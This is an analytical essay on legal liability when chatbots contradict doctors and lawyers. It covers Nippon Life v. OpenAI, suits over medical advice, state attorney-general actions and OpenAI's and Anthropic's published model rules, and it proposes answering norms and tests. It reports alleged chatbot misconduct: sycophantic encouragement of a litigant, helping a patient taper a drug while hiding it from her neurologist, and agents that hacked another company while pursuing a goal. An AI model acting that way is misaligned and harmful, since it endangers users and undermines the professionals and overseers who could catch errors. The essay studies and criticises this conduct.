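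Eran Kahana, writing for Stanford Law School, thinks Nippon's better case is about the chatbot's design. He distinguishes liability for what a chatbot said from liability for what its maker allowed it to say. Courts that took the first approach might have to judge every disputed conversation. Under the second, they could ask whether the maker had controls against a foreseeable kind of harm, and the answer would apply to every user.

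Kahana argues that OpenAI should have foreseen that people in legal disputes would rely on ChatGPT, that it could have chosen a safer design, and that this design would have prevented the harm. His design would always refuse to give legal conclusions about a user's own case, and users could not override the refusal. It would also state which local rules and case details the system lacked, and outsiders would vet it before release.

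Kahana's first step is convincing, although one piece of his evidence is weaker than it looks. He says that Nippon's complaint attributes Dela Torre's trust in ChatGPT to OpenAI's marketing of its bar exam score, but the complaint mentions the score without alleging that she had heard of it.

His safer design would have the same drawbacks as a ban on unlicensed legal advice. It would block useful warnings about a lawyer's mistakes, and it would more plausibly have stopped Dela Torre's motions than stopped the remark about gaslighting.

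Another obstacle is that Illinois courts, since *Moorman Manufacturing v. National Tank* (1982), have refused with a few exceptions to let people recover purely financial losses through product liability or negligence. Nippon lost only money, so Kahana's theory fits its case less well than an injured patient's. The rule could also defeat a claim by a client who fired her lawyer on a chatbot's advice and lost a good settlement. It does not cover intentional wrongs such as tortious interference, which may be why Nippon chose a claim that requires it to prove OpenAI's intent.

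In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. The case was still pending when Kalish described it on October 9, and no later ruling appears to have been reported.

### Whether a company can intend something through its model

OpenAI argues that Nippon can't win because ChatGPT only predicts text. In a passage quoted by Kalish, the company says its chatbot "does not and cannot have the requisite level of knowledge and intent". Nippon replies that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that OpenAI showed its own intent in how it trained the model.

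In its complaint, Nippon describes that intent as a wish to keep users engaged. It claims that OpenAI built ChatGPT to prolong conversations, and that ChatGPT encouraged Dela Torre to break the settlement so she would keep chatting. Even if that is true, OpenAI could want customers to keep using ChatGPT without wanting one of them to break a contract.

The law also treats someone as intending a result that they know is practically certain. Nippon needs to show that OpenAI knew about this particular settlement. OpenAI may well be practically certain that some user will break a contract with ChatGPT's help this week, but that can hardly be enough, because the same is true of companies that sell telephones or word processors.

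Nippon says that OpenAI knew about the settlement because Dela Torre described it to ChatGPT. Kalish reports that in its later brief Nippon also alleges that OpenAI knew about the chats through its monitoring. A company is normally treated as knowing what its employees learn at work, but ChatGPT isn't an employee, and a message can be stored on a server without anyone reading it. If an OpenAI reviewer had flagged the conversation, Nippon's case would be much stronger.

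In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court faced a similar problem with trading programs that had made contracts at absurd prices. The court looked at what the programmer knew and intended when writing the software. That approach would favour OpenAI, whose engineers presumably knew nothing about Nippon. But the trading programs followed fixed rules, so their programmer could predict what they would do in a given situation. OpenAI's engineers can't predict ChatGPT's answers in that way, and a court might not let the company benefit from its engineers' ignorance.

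Nippon also argues that the model behaves as if it had intentions. Kalish writes that Nippon cites Stanford legal scholars who found that AI agents persist, adapt and strategize without human correction, which courts often treat as signs of intent in people. OpenAI answers that persistence isn't enough to show intent, because the AI would have to *desire* the outcome.

OpenAI's own language has made it harder for the company to maintain that talk of a model's knowledge or goals is always a mistake. After a group of its AI agents hacked into another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on a goal. Nippon has drawn the court's attention to this description. The comparison has limits, since the agents were pursuing a task on their own, while ChatGPT was answering Dela Torre's messages. Such language can also be figurative, as when engineers say that a thermostat "wants"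 to keep a room warm.

A court could avoid the dispute by relying on negligence or product liability, which require no intent. That route is easier for Winters and for Wan's parents, whose claims are for physical harm.

### What the user would have done otherwise

A plaintiff usually has to prove that the harm probably wouldn't have happened without the defendant's wrongdoing. If ChatGPT had refused to help Wan lower her dose, she might have asked her neurologist, consulted another chatbot or stopped the drug without a plan.

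The experiment on lung screening by Madanay and colleagues shows how demanding this test can be. An AI system that disagreed with the radiologist raised the share of participants who chose immediate imaging from 37 to 52.1 percent. If the AI put nobody off imaging, its share of the responsibility for those choices was:

(52.1 − 37.0) / 52.1 ≈ 29 percent

If one of those participants sued over the choice and had no other evidence, the claim would fail because the AI probably didn't cause it. Real plaintiffs may have better evidence, since their messages can show what they planned before the chatbot answered and how their plans changed afterward.

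A prior wish to leave a professional or stop a drug weakens a claim but doesn't defeat it, because many patients want to stop a drug and never do. The main question is whether the user would have acted on the wish anyway, at about the same time and in about the same way. Wan herself asked about cutting pills without telling her doctor. But she had earlier taken a worry about another drug to him and got a change, so she might well have gone to him again if ChatGPT had told her to. Her repeated concerns also suggest that she was open to persuasion.

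Winters's case is harder to judge. He stayed at home although people in his church thought he should go to the hospital, so he might have ignored the same advice from ChatGPT. But ChatGPT's alleged praise came just when they were questioning his choice, and it may have helped him resist them.

The plaintiff must then show that the user's action caused the injury. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's yearly risk of sudden death is 1 percent on an epilepsy drug and 3 percent after she stops it. If she stops and dies, the chance that she would have survived on the drug is (3 − 1) / 3, or about 67 percent. If stopping raised the risk only to 1.5 percent, the chance would be about 33 percent. Stopping is therefore more likely than not the cause of death only if it more than doubles the risk. Many American courts use doubling of the risk as a rough guide, though a patient's own medical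 history can change the estimate.

Uncertainty compounds with each step. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the patient wouldn't have stopped without the chatbot, and a 67 percent chance that stopping caused her death. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is only about 47 percent. A jury that considered each step separately could accept both, even though the whole chain is slightly more likely to be false than true.

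Dela Torre already wanted to reopen her case, which creates a similar problem for Nippon. Nippon concedes this in its complaint by repeatedly saying that ChatGPT "encouraged and reinforced" her desire. Without ChatGPT, she might have written one motion herself or found a lawyer willing to file it, but she is very unlikely to have filed dozens.

A court could therefore conclude that ChatGPT caused most of the later paperwork but didn't cause her to break the settlement. Nippon might then recover the cost of answering the extra filings, but only if it could prove a legal wrong that covered them, which the narrow definition of "process" would make difficult.

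### The user's choice and the small print

OpenAI's most natural defence is that Dela Torre made her own decisions. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) quotes the company saying that whether she made appropriate arguments "is a question of her actions". In Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), OpenAI argues that Nippon should direct its complaint at people who misuse the chatbot. Nippon could still seek penalties from Dela Torre in her own cases, but she describes herself as disabled and poor and may be unable to pay.

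When users sue, their own fault usually reduces the damages but doesn't end the case. If a California jury put Winters's loss at $1 million and found him 40 percent responsible, he would receive $600,000. In Illinois, a plaintiff who bears more than half of the fault recovers nothing. OpenAI would say that an adult knows a chatbot isn't a doctor. Winters could answer that he was ill and frightened, and that ChatGPT had encouraged him to rely on it.

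OpenAI also says users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice. Such terms may count against a user, but Nippon never agreed to them. Kahana argues that a disclaimer can't excuse an unreasonably dangerous design. That is generally right for physical injuries, though a prominent warning can affect whether a design is unreasonably dangerous.

Disclaimers helped OpenAI defeat a defamation claim in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host had embezzled money, and the host sued. A Georgia judge rejected the claim, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong. But the journalist soon realized that the answer was false, whereas Wan and Winters allegedly acted on the answers they received.

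The sources disagree about when OpenAI banned tailored legal advice in its terms. Nippon gives the date as October 29, 2025, while Kahana and National Law Review's *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026) both put it in October 2024. Nippon's exact date is more credible. Dela Torre uploaded her lawyer's letter in January 2025, so OpenAI could say that she broke the rules only if the 2024 date is correct.

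The later date also weakens Kahana's view that the new terms amount to an admission. Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a precaution taken after an injury to prove a defect or fault, because companies might otherwise avoid making their products safer.

### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for information "provided by another information content provider", which is why a forum usually isn't liable for a member's bad medical advice. The law fits a chatbot poorly because OpenAI's own model writes the answer. Wan didn't supply the schedule for stopping her drug, although OpenAI could argue that the user supplied the facts and the request. Character.AI did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss the *Garcia* suit.

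The company relied on the First Amendment instead. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, courts have dismissed many negligence and product claims over allegedly harmful speech, including speech that preceded a suicide. Conway said she was "not prepared" to call the chatbot's output speech "at this stage". But she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output, according to an Associated Press report on Middle Tennessee State University's website.

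*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, calls this part of the ruling strange because the company's role is unclear if it doesn't claim to be the publisher. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls Conway's analysis cursory. The criticism is fair, since she postponed the hardest issue and, because of the settlement, will never have to resolve it in that case.

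The two defences also conflict, because the more firmly a company claims a chatbot's answers as its own speech, the less plausibly it can say that someone else provided them.

Free speech law may protect some of the disputed answers better than others. ChatGPT's alleged remark that a lawyer's letter was gaslighting resembles an opinion, and courts are reluctant to punish opinions. But courts have long held doctors liable for negligent instructions to individual patients, even though those instructions are speech. If a court compared ChatGPT with a doctor rather than an author, it would probably give a dosing schedule little protection.

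### Suits by the states

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They accuse the company of breaking consumer-protection laws, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents or authorities, which resembles the secrecy in Wan's case.

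The suits mainly concern children, and the displacement of professional advisers is at most a small part of them. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition accuses OpenAI of inadequate warnings and cites the parents' suit over a fatal combination of drugs. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said the states sued separately so that each could use its own consumer law.

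Those laws could reduce how much the states have to prove about causation. A state can often win by showing that a company's statements were likely to mislead ordinary consumers about something important, without proving that a particular patient believed them and was harmed. It still has to identify a misleading statement or omission. A wrong answer alone may not qualify, but a claim that ChatGPT is safe for health questions might, if OpenAI knew otherwise.

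The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). OpenAI says it already has protections for teenagers and wants rules that cover the whole industry. The suits are at an early stage. In August, Meta reached an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over social media's effects on children. The settlement shows how much pressure such suits can create, but it sets no legal precedent for chatbots.

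Florida also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, and Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes a similar suit. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that Florida added negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance to its consumer claim, and wants up to $10,000 per violation. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. At the maximum rate, a thousand violations would cost OpenAI $10 million, and one violation for each of a million users would cost it $10 billion.

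### Remedies against a human professional

A client who sues her lawyer for malpractice often has to prove a case within a case, showing both that the lawyer made a careless mistake and that she would otherwise have won or settled for more. Even if Dela Torre's lawyers did press her to sign a blank page, she would still have to show that she could have got a better result from Nippon. She would have to show the same in a claim against OpenAI, which would also raise the disputes about duty and purely financial loss.

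A licensed professional owes the client a recognized duty and often has insurance to pay a judgment. A client can also dispute the fee, or complain to the licensing body without proving financial loss. OpenAI has far more money than most lawyers, but no licensing body can suspend ChatGPT. The nearest equivalent is a court order. Nelson's parents want the court to make OpenAI pause ChatGPT Health until independent scientific testing shows it is safe. Such an order could protect many more people than one doctor's suspension, but it would also take the service away from users it helps.

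An injured patient could recover more from OpenAI than from a doctor for some kinds of harm. California limits what a patient can recover from a negligent healthcare provider for pain and other non-financial harm, generally to $470,000 in 2026, or $650,000 if the patient dies. OpenAI isn't a licensed provider, so the limit probably wouldn't protect it.

A user who follows a chatbot can also lose a claim against the professional. A doctor who doesn't know that a patient has stopped her tablets will usually not be negligent for treating her as if she were taking them. In Illinois, a client generally has two years to sue a lawyer after she knew, or should have known, of the harm. If she spends those years on hopeless motions against her former opponent, she may run out of time to sue the lawyer who caused the harm.

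## How a model should answer when it disagrees with the user's professional

The published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic allow their chatbots to give answers that conflict with a professional's advice, although a company that worried only about lawsuits might train its chatbot never to contradict a doctor or a lawyer. The rules give less guidance on how to word a conflicting answer for someone who may act on it the same day.

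### OpenAI's rule on regulated advice

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The October 27, 2025 version tells them to "provide information without giving regulated advice" (OpenAI, 2025). On legal, medical and financial questions, a model should inform the user but leave definitive advice to a licensed professional. It should also add a short disclaimer or suggest qualified help where appropriate.

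The rule still allows a good deal of help, as OpenAI's sample answers show. When a user asks whether to buy Acme shares, OpenAI counts a bare refusal as a violation. The approved answer mentions that index funds suit most people better and offers to set out the case for and against Acme, without giving a yes or no. In another sample, where a user gets dizzy on standing up, the model may explain that a sudden drop in blood pressure typically causes this and say when to see a doctor. It must not tell the user "You have orthostatic hypotension", the medical name for that drop. By this standard, ChatGPT should not have told Scott Winters that he had dysautonomia, as his lawyers allege it did.

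Neither sample involves a professional who has already given an opinion. If the dizzy user's doctor had blamed anxiety, the model could still explain the drop in blood pressure, and the user might well take this as contradicting the doctor. The rule limits how definite the answer may be but gives no guidance on how much weight the doctor's opinion deserves.

### Who can override the rule

OpenAI ranks its rules by who may override them. Nobody can override a root-level rule, and only OpenAI can change a system-level one. A company that builds a product on the model can switch off developer-level rules, which rank next, and any user can switch off user-level rules by asking. Guidelines rank lowest, and even hints from the context can override them.

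The October 2025 Model Spec puts the rule on regulated advice at developer level, so Bowen Wan, as a user, had no authority to override it. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a review of the February 2025 version, lists the rule at the same level. A root-level rule also forbids "advice that if improper could result in immediate physical harm". A plan to stop an epilepsy drug within weeks arguably breaks that rule, though OpenAI could dispute whether a harm that takes weeks is immediate.

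The worry about users is more justified for mental health. OpenAI tells its models not to diagnose or recommend specific medication in these conversations, but users can override that instruction. Wan's first plan concerned an antidepressant, so she could have turned off this protection by asking. The rule on regulated advice would still have applied.

ChatGPT therefore seems to have given Wan help that the written rules already prohibited. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well the models follow it. Moving the rule to root level would have helped Wan little unless the model also followed it through thousands of messages.

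Developers can override the rule, which is useful for products such as a hospital's tool for its own doctors. But this also lets a clinic instruct its patients' chatbot never to contradict the clinic's staff. Another root-level rule forbids a model from quietly applying such an instruction in a way that misleads the user, so a patient who asks about a suspicious dose should at least learn that the chatbot can't comment on it. However, OpenAI makes an exception for instructions that the developer has marked as confidential, which is a worrying gap when the patient is asking about the clinic's own mistake.

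OpenAI has revised the document several times since. In August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, it added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits and clarified how models should handle unsupported premises. "My lawyer is gaslighting me" is often such a premise. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* then announced a version organized around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty, human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes following relevant professional norms, while agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Those two values conflict when a patient wants to leave a good doctor.

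Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has already made. Similarly, if a client is about to fire her lawyer, the chatbot can mention a deadline she may have forgotten, but it should leave the choice to her.

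Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a model learns little from them about difficult cases. Disagreeing with a competent professional who has seen more of the evidence is one such case.

### Usage policies and the "brilliant friend"

OpenAI also has rules for users. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, an alert from the law firm Baker Donelson, quotes the October 2025 ban on using OpenAI's services for "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The firm reads the change as an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* says Google and Anthropic also protect themselves with disclaimers. It quotes Brenda Leong, a lawyer who works on AI, who says people must understand that the machine is not their lawyer.

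The policy may be older than the October 2025 change. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reports that earlier versions already included a line about advice that "requires a license", and that OpenAI made the change to unify its rules across products. That could explain why Nippon and Eran Kahana give dates a year apart for the ban.

The policy's condition about a licensed professional is more useful than its ban. A client who takes ChatGPT's answer to her lawyer still has a professional involved, but a client who fires her lawyer because of the answer does not. The policy therefore comes close to distinguishing between getting a second opinion and replacing the professional. But it makes the user responsible for involving the professional, and she has probably never read it. The model could instead suggest that she take the answer to her lawyer.

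Anthropic's principles for Claude start instead from the idea of a "brilliant friend" with a professional's knowledge. This friend talks frankly about the person's own situation, without the caution that comes from fear of liability, and knows when to refer them to someone else. Anthropic also says that Claude should encourage only the kind of reliance that people would endorse on reflection, and that if someone depends on it for emotional support, it should care whether they have other support too.

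Acting like a friend is only partly a good model for how Claude should answer when it disagrees with a user's professional. A friend who is also a doctor may catch something that a hurried physician missed, but friends tend to side with the user after hearing only the user's account. Claude was sycophantic most often in conversations about spirituality and relationships, where users mostly want the kind of answer a friend would give. A better test is whether the user would, on reflection, endorse the way they relied on Claude. A client might be glad that Claude helped her ask her lawyer harder questions, but she would be less glad if she had no lawyer a week before a deadline.

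### How doctors and lawyers give second opinions

Human professionals have long had to contradict one another, and their rules for doing so have changed. In its first code of ethics, in 1847, the American Medical Association (AMA) told doctors who met a colleague's patient to avoid meddling questions and do nothing that might weaken the patient's trust in the colleague. This kept rivals from poaching patients with sly hints, but it also meant that other doctors wouldn't warn a patient whose doctor was bad.

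The AMA's current code tells doctors to assure patients that they may seek a second opinion. A doctor who gives one should explain the findings and recommendations clearly. Doctors also may not drop a patient solely for consulting someone they didn't recommend. A chatbot that always deferred to the user's doctor would bring back much of the AMA's 1847 rule.

The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, generally forbid a lawyer to discuss a case with another lawyer's client. An official comment allows the discussion if the client is seeking advice and the lawyer has no other role in the matter. The client decides whether to settle and may fire the lawyer at any time, with or without a good reason. The fired lawyer must still take reasonable steps to protect the client, such as handing over papers and allowing time to hire someone else.

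Neither profession therefore obliges a patient or client to stay loyal to the first adviser, and a chatbot need not be stricter about a user's freedom to leave. But it has reason to be more modest about its own opinion than a second doctor, who can examine the patient and, with permission, phone the first doctor. A chatbot can do neither, so it depends on the user to bring it the results.

### Choosing between two experts

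Even a perfectly fair second opinion leaves the client with two advisers who disagree about a matter she can't judge herself. The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) and identified five kinds of evidence that a novice can use without becoming an expert. The table applies them to a client who has a lawyer's letter and a chatbot's answer.

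| Goldman's evidence | The lawyer | The chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments on each side | Can he answer the chatbot's objections? | Does it deal with his reasons, or only his tone? |
| Agreement of other experts | What does a second lawyer think? | A new chat with the same model adds little |
| Credentials | Licence, specialism, disciplinary record | Exam scores, usually with all the facts supplied |
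| Interests and biases | How do his fees depend on her choice? | Does it agree with whatever she suggests? |
| Track record | Results in similar cases | Results with accounts as incomplete as hers |

A lawyer's financial interests can be a reason to trust his advice as well as a reason to doubt it. If he charges by the hour and advises the user to settle, his advice deserves some extra trust, because a trial would earn him more. If he takes a share of the winnings, a quick settlement may pay him well for little work. A chatbot could ask how the user pays the lawyer before it comments on his motives.

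Goldman warned that a quick, smooth reply is an unreliable sign of expertise, because it may reflect skill in debate. Chatbots reply quickly and smoothly whether they are right or wrong, so a client who judges by fluency will favour the chatbot almost every time.

He also argues that a guru's follower who would repeat the guru's opinion whether or not it was true gives an outsider no further reason to believe it. The same applies to a chatbot that endorses every suspicion a client brings, or one that always endorses the lawyer, because a model's opinion is worth having only if it would have been different had the facts been different.

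### Four possible policies

Kahana's proposed design for legal chatbots, which would always refuse to give conclusions about a user's own case, is the strictest policy. Compliance is easy to check, and users can't easily argue the model out of the rule. For example, a model that never gives patients a dosing schedule can't be persuaded to give a dangerous one. This matters because models in the experiments by Manoranjan and colleagues abandoned correct diagnoses when a patient merely insisted. But refusal also blocks useful warnings, and the user can put the same question to a less careful chatbot.

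A model could instead answer freely but defer to the professional whenever the two disagree. The professional has usually seen more of the case, and a chatbot with a one-sided account can be less reliable even if it would be more reliable with the full file. But a general policy of deference discards the chatbot's opinion exactly when it might prevent a mistake, and it also protects dishonest professionals.

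Those who want the model to give a frank, independent view can cite the modern rules that require doctors and lawyers to give patients and clients candid advice, even when it embarrasses a colleague. Adults are entitled to hear that their doctor may be wrong. But if a client supplies all the facts along with an accusation, the model's frank answer may not be independent, because it may mostly restate her own opinion in better wording.

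The remaining policy is to give a view but protect the relationship. OpenAI already has a similar policy for friends and family, a root-level rule on respecting real-world ties. In one sample conversation, a user wants to stop talking to friends who never understand. OpenAI prefers an answer that asks whether the user has told the friends how they feel, and rejects one that agrees people let one another down and suggests relying on the chatbot. A client who feels her lawyer doesn't listen could get much the same reply.

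Protecting the user's relationship with the professional makes it more likely that someone with the facts the chatbot lacks will see its objection. If the objection is sound, the professional can act on it. The policy's weakness is that some relationships ought to end. Some people turn to a chatbot because a provider has ignored them, and telling them to try the same provider again could be bad advice.

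This last policy still seems the best default, except that the model should protect the user's access to competent, well-informed help, which usually means the current professional but sometimes a different one. The model would then have no reason to soften its view of the advice, but it would still need to be careful about what the user does next.

### Answering the client with the lawyer's letter

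The client in the hypothetical asked whether her lawyer was misleading her, which is a question about his motives. A model should address his advice first, because she can check whether an offer is fair, but neither she nor the model can determine his motives from a letter. It should name the documents it hasn't seen. Since the lawyer isn't there to defend himself, it should also give the strongest reason he may be right, then suggest questions that he could answer. The following answer was written as an illustration.

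> **Illustration**
>
> I can't tell from this letter whether your lawyer is misleading you. It's curt, but curt advice can be right. He says the offer is fair and you would probably do worse at trial, but he gives no figures for either claim. I haven't seen your file or your employer's evidence, and he may know of a weakness he didn't want to put in writing. I'd ask him what you could realistically win, how likely that is, what a trial would cost you, what the weakest part of your case is, and when the offer expires. If he won't answer, I'd see another employment lawyer before that date. Until then, I'd keep him, because there may be deadlines neither of us knows about. I'd also avoid pasting in more of his letters for now, because in some courts that could make it harder to keep them private.

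Someone who already distrusts her lawyer may not want to hear that he could have a good reason. She may also suspect that he will invent answers to protect himself, so the questions are about amounts, odds and dates, which a second lawyer could check in an hour.

A model that states the professional's best case could easily invent an excuse for a lawyer who had not read the file, because language models are good at producing plausible explanations. It should present the professional's reason as a possibility and, where it can, name the fact that would confirm it. In this answer, that fact is the weakest part of her case.

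A model shouldn't change its answer because a user says it is taking her lawyer's side, but it should change it a great deal if she adds that the offer expired yesterday and her lawyer never told her. Graciela Dela Torre's case shows why this distinction matters. A good answer would have pointed to the signed release as the main obstacle, whatever the tone of the letter. It would also have taken her later claim about a blank signature page seriously and suggested asking a different lawyer about it.

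### How much checking a decision deserves

Asking more questions takes time, and sometimes the user has none. A simple calculation shows when checking is worth it. Let *p* be the chance that the chatbot is right, *L* the loss if the user acts on its advice and it is wrong, and *G* the gain if it is right. On average, acting at once brings *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Suppose the user can first have the advice checked at a cost of *c*, that the check reveals the truth and that the gain is still available afterward. Checking then brings *pG* − *c*, so it is the better choice when:

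(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

Suppose a client would lose $40,000 by firing a lawyer who turns out to be right, and an hour with another lawyer costs $400. Even if the chatbot is 90 percent likely to be right, firing the lawyer immediately has an expected loss of $4,000, ten times the cost of a second opinion. The client would have to be more than 99 percent sure the chatbot was right for the second opinion not to be worth $400. These figures are invented, and a second opinion doesn't always reveal who is right, but a large, irreversible loss will usually outweigh a modest fee.

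The same inequality supports acting quickly in an emergency. If a doctor has called someone's chest pain harmless and the chatbot suspects a heart attack, acting on a false alarm would mean a wasted evening and a hospital bill, while waiting until the surgery opens could kill the patient. Here *c* is enormous and *L* is fairly small, so the model should tell the patient to call an ambulance without first writing questions for the doctor. The model's caution should therefore depend on what the user would lose by acting and by waiting, rather than on whether it is contradicting a doctor.

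### Answering a patient who wants to stop a drug

Wrongly stopping an epilepsy drug can be fatal, while checking with the neurologist first may mean only a few more days of side effects. If the patient hides the change, the neurologist no longer knows what the patient is taking and can't catch the mistake.

OpenAI has come close to a rule on this. Under its principles for users aged 13 to 17, added in December 2025, the model should refuse to take part in "any efforts to conceal harm". For adults, OpenAI has a sample conversation in which a user wants to starve without others noticing, and the approved answer describes the hiding itself as unhealthy. Wan was 31 and asked about tablets, but the reason for the rule applies to her too.

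> **Illustration:** You may be right about the side effects. Some people taking lamotrigine do have trouble concentrating or finding words, and that's a good reason to ask for a change. But I'm asking you not to cut the dose yourself, because stopping too fast can bring on seizures, and I don't know your history or your other medicines. I won't help hide this from your neurologist, because he'd misread whatever happened next. I can help you write to him now: "I have interviews in three weeks and I'm losing words. Can we lower the dose safely or try another drug? Please tell me how soon you can answer." If you've already missed doses, he or a pharmacist needs to know today how many, and it's important to ask before going straight back to the full dose. If a seizure lasts more than five minutes, someone should call an ambulance.

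In this answer, the model takes the patient's complaint seriously and refuses only to help hide the change. Patients have a right to refuse treatment and don't have to mention that they used a chatbot. Someone who is afraid of their doctor can tell a pharmacist or another doctor instead, and the model can help with that.

A harder case is the patient who replies that they will stop tomorrow regardless and will tell nobody. The model would probably do better to explain the danger of stopping suddenly, list the signs that need urgent help and offer again to contact someone who can supervise the change than to give the patient a slow schedule. A gradual reduction is usually safer than an abrupt one, and health workers make similar compromises with people who inject drugs. But those workers can see the person again, whereas a chatbot's schedule may look like medical approval and make it easier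 to avoid the doctor, as ChatGPT's plan seems to have done for Wan. This recommendation depends on a judgment about which mistake is worse, and a study of such patients could show that it is wrong.

### Answering a client whose adviser is cheating them

Some users are right to suspect their professional of serious wrongdoing, and a careful model could fail them by listing innocent explanations while they lose their money. Suppose a man made out two cheques to his financial adviser personally, at the adviser's request, for deposit in his investment account. He uploads the cheques and a statement from the custodian, the firm that holds his investments. The statement shows neither deposit.

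> **Illustration:** This looks like theft, and I'd act today. Money for your investment account should go to the custodian. I can't think of a good reason for your adviser to have the cheques made out to himself, and the custodian's statement shows that neither deposit arrived. A slow transfer might explain a missing deposit, but not the name on the cheques. I wouldn't send him anything more or warn him yet. I'd call the custodian on the number from its own website, ask about both deposits and have it block withdrawals. I'd also save copies of everything, then report this to your state's securities regulator and ask a lawyer how to recover the money.

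A user can take questions about a curt letter back to an honest lawyer, who can explain it, but a dishonest adviser who hears the questions first may move the money or destroy records. When the adviser may be dishonest, the model should instead suggest that the client take his questions to the custodian, who has the relevant facts and less reason to lie.

The accusation is strong because it rests on documents the client can verify with one phone call. If he had uploaded no documents and said only that his adviser "seems shady", the model should have suggested the same call without mentioning theft. A false accusation could ruin an honest adviser's reputation, but a temporary block on withdrawals is easy to lift, so the client can take protective steps before anyone is sure.

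Plain language is just as important when a professional has made an honest but dangerous mistake. OpenAI's own samples are too tentative here. In the approved answer about a strong smell of gas in the kitchen, the model tells the user they "might consider leaving the area immediately". A patient whose label shows ten times the usual dose needs a firmer warning, such as "This may be a dangerous error. Don't take the next tablet until a pharmacist has confirmed the dose. Call one now." The chatbot could be wrong about the dose, since some patients need unusual amounts, but the pharmacist can settle that in minutes.

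### Testing whether a model follows these norms

Developers could test these norms with pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact. In one version of the lawyer's letter, the client has signed a valid release. In the other, the lawyer has overlooked a deadline next week. The client is equally angry in both and asks the same leading question. A sycophantic model would side with her both times and a deferential one with the lawyer both times, while a useful model would give a different answer in each case.

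A model should be scored on the difference between how often it objects to bad advice and how often it objects to good advice. The sycophantic chatbot in the earlier calculation, which endorsed 80 percent of justified suspicions and 60 percent of mistaken ones, would score only 20 percentage points.

Such a test should also run for many messages, because Winters's lawyers allege that reminders to see a doctor became rarer as his conversations grew longer. Some of the test users should leave out the decisive fact unless the model asks for it, because real clients often do, like the business owner with the late shipment.
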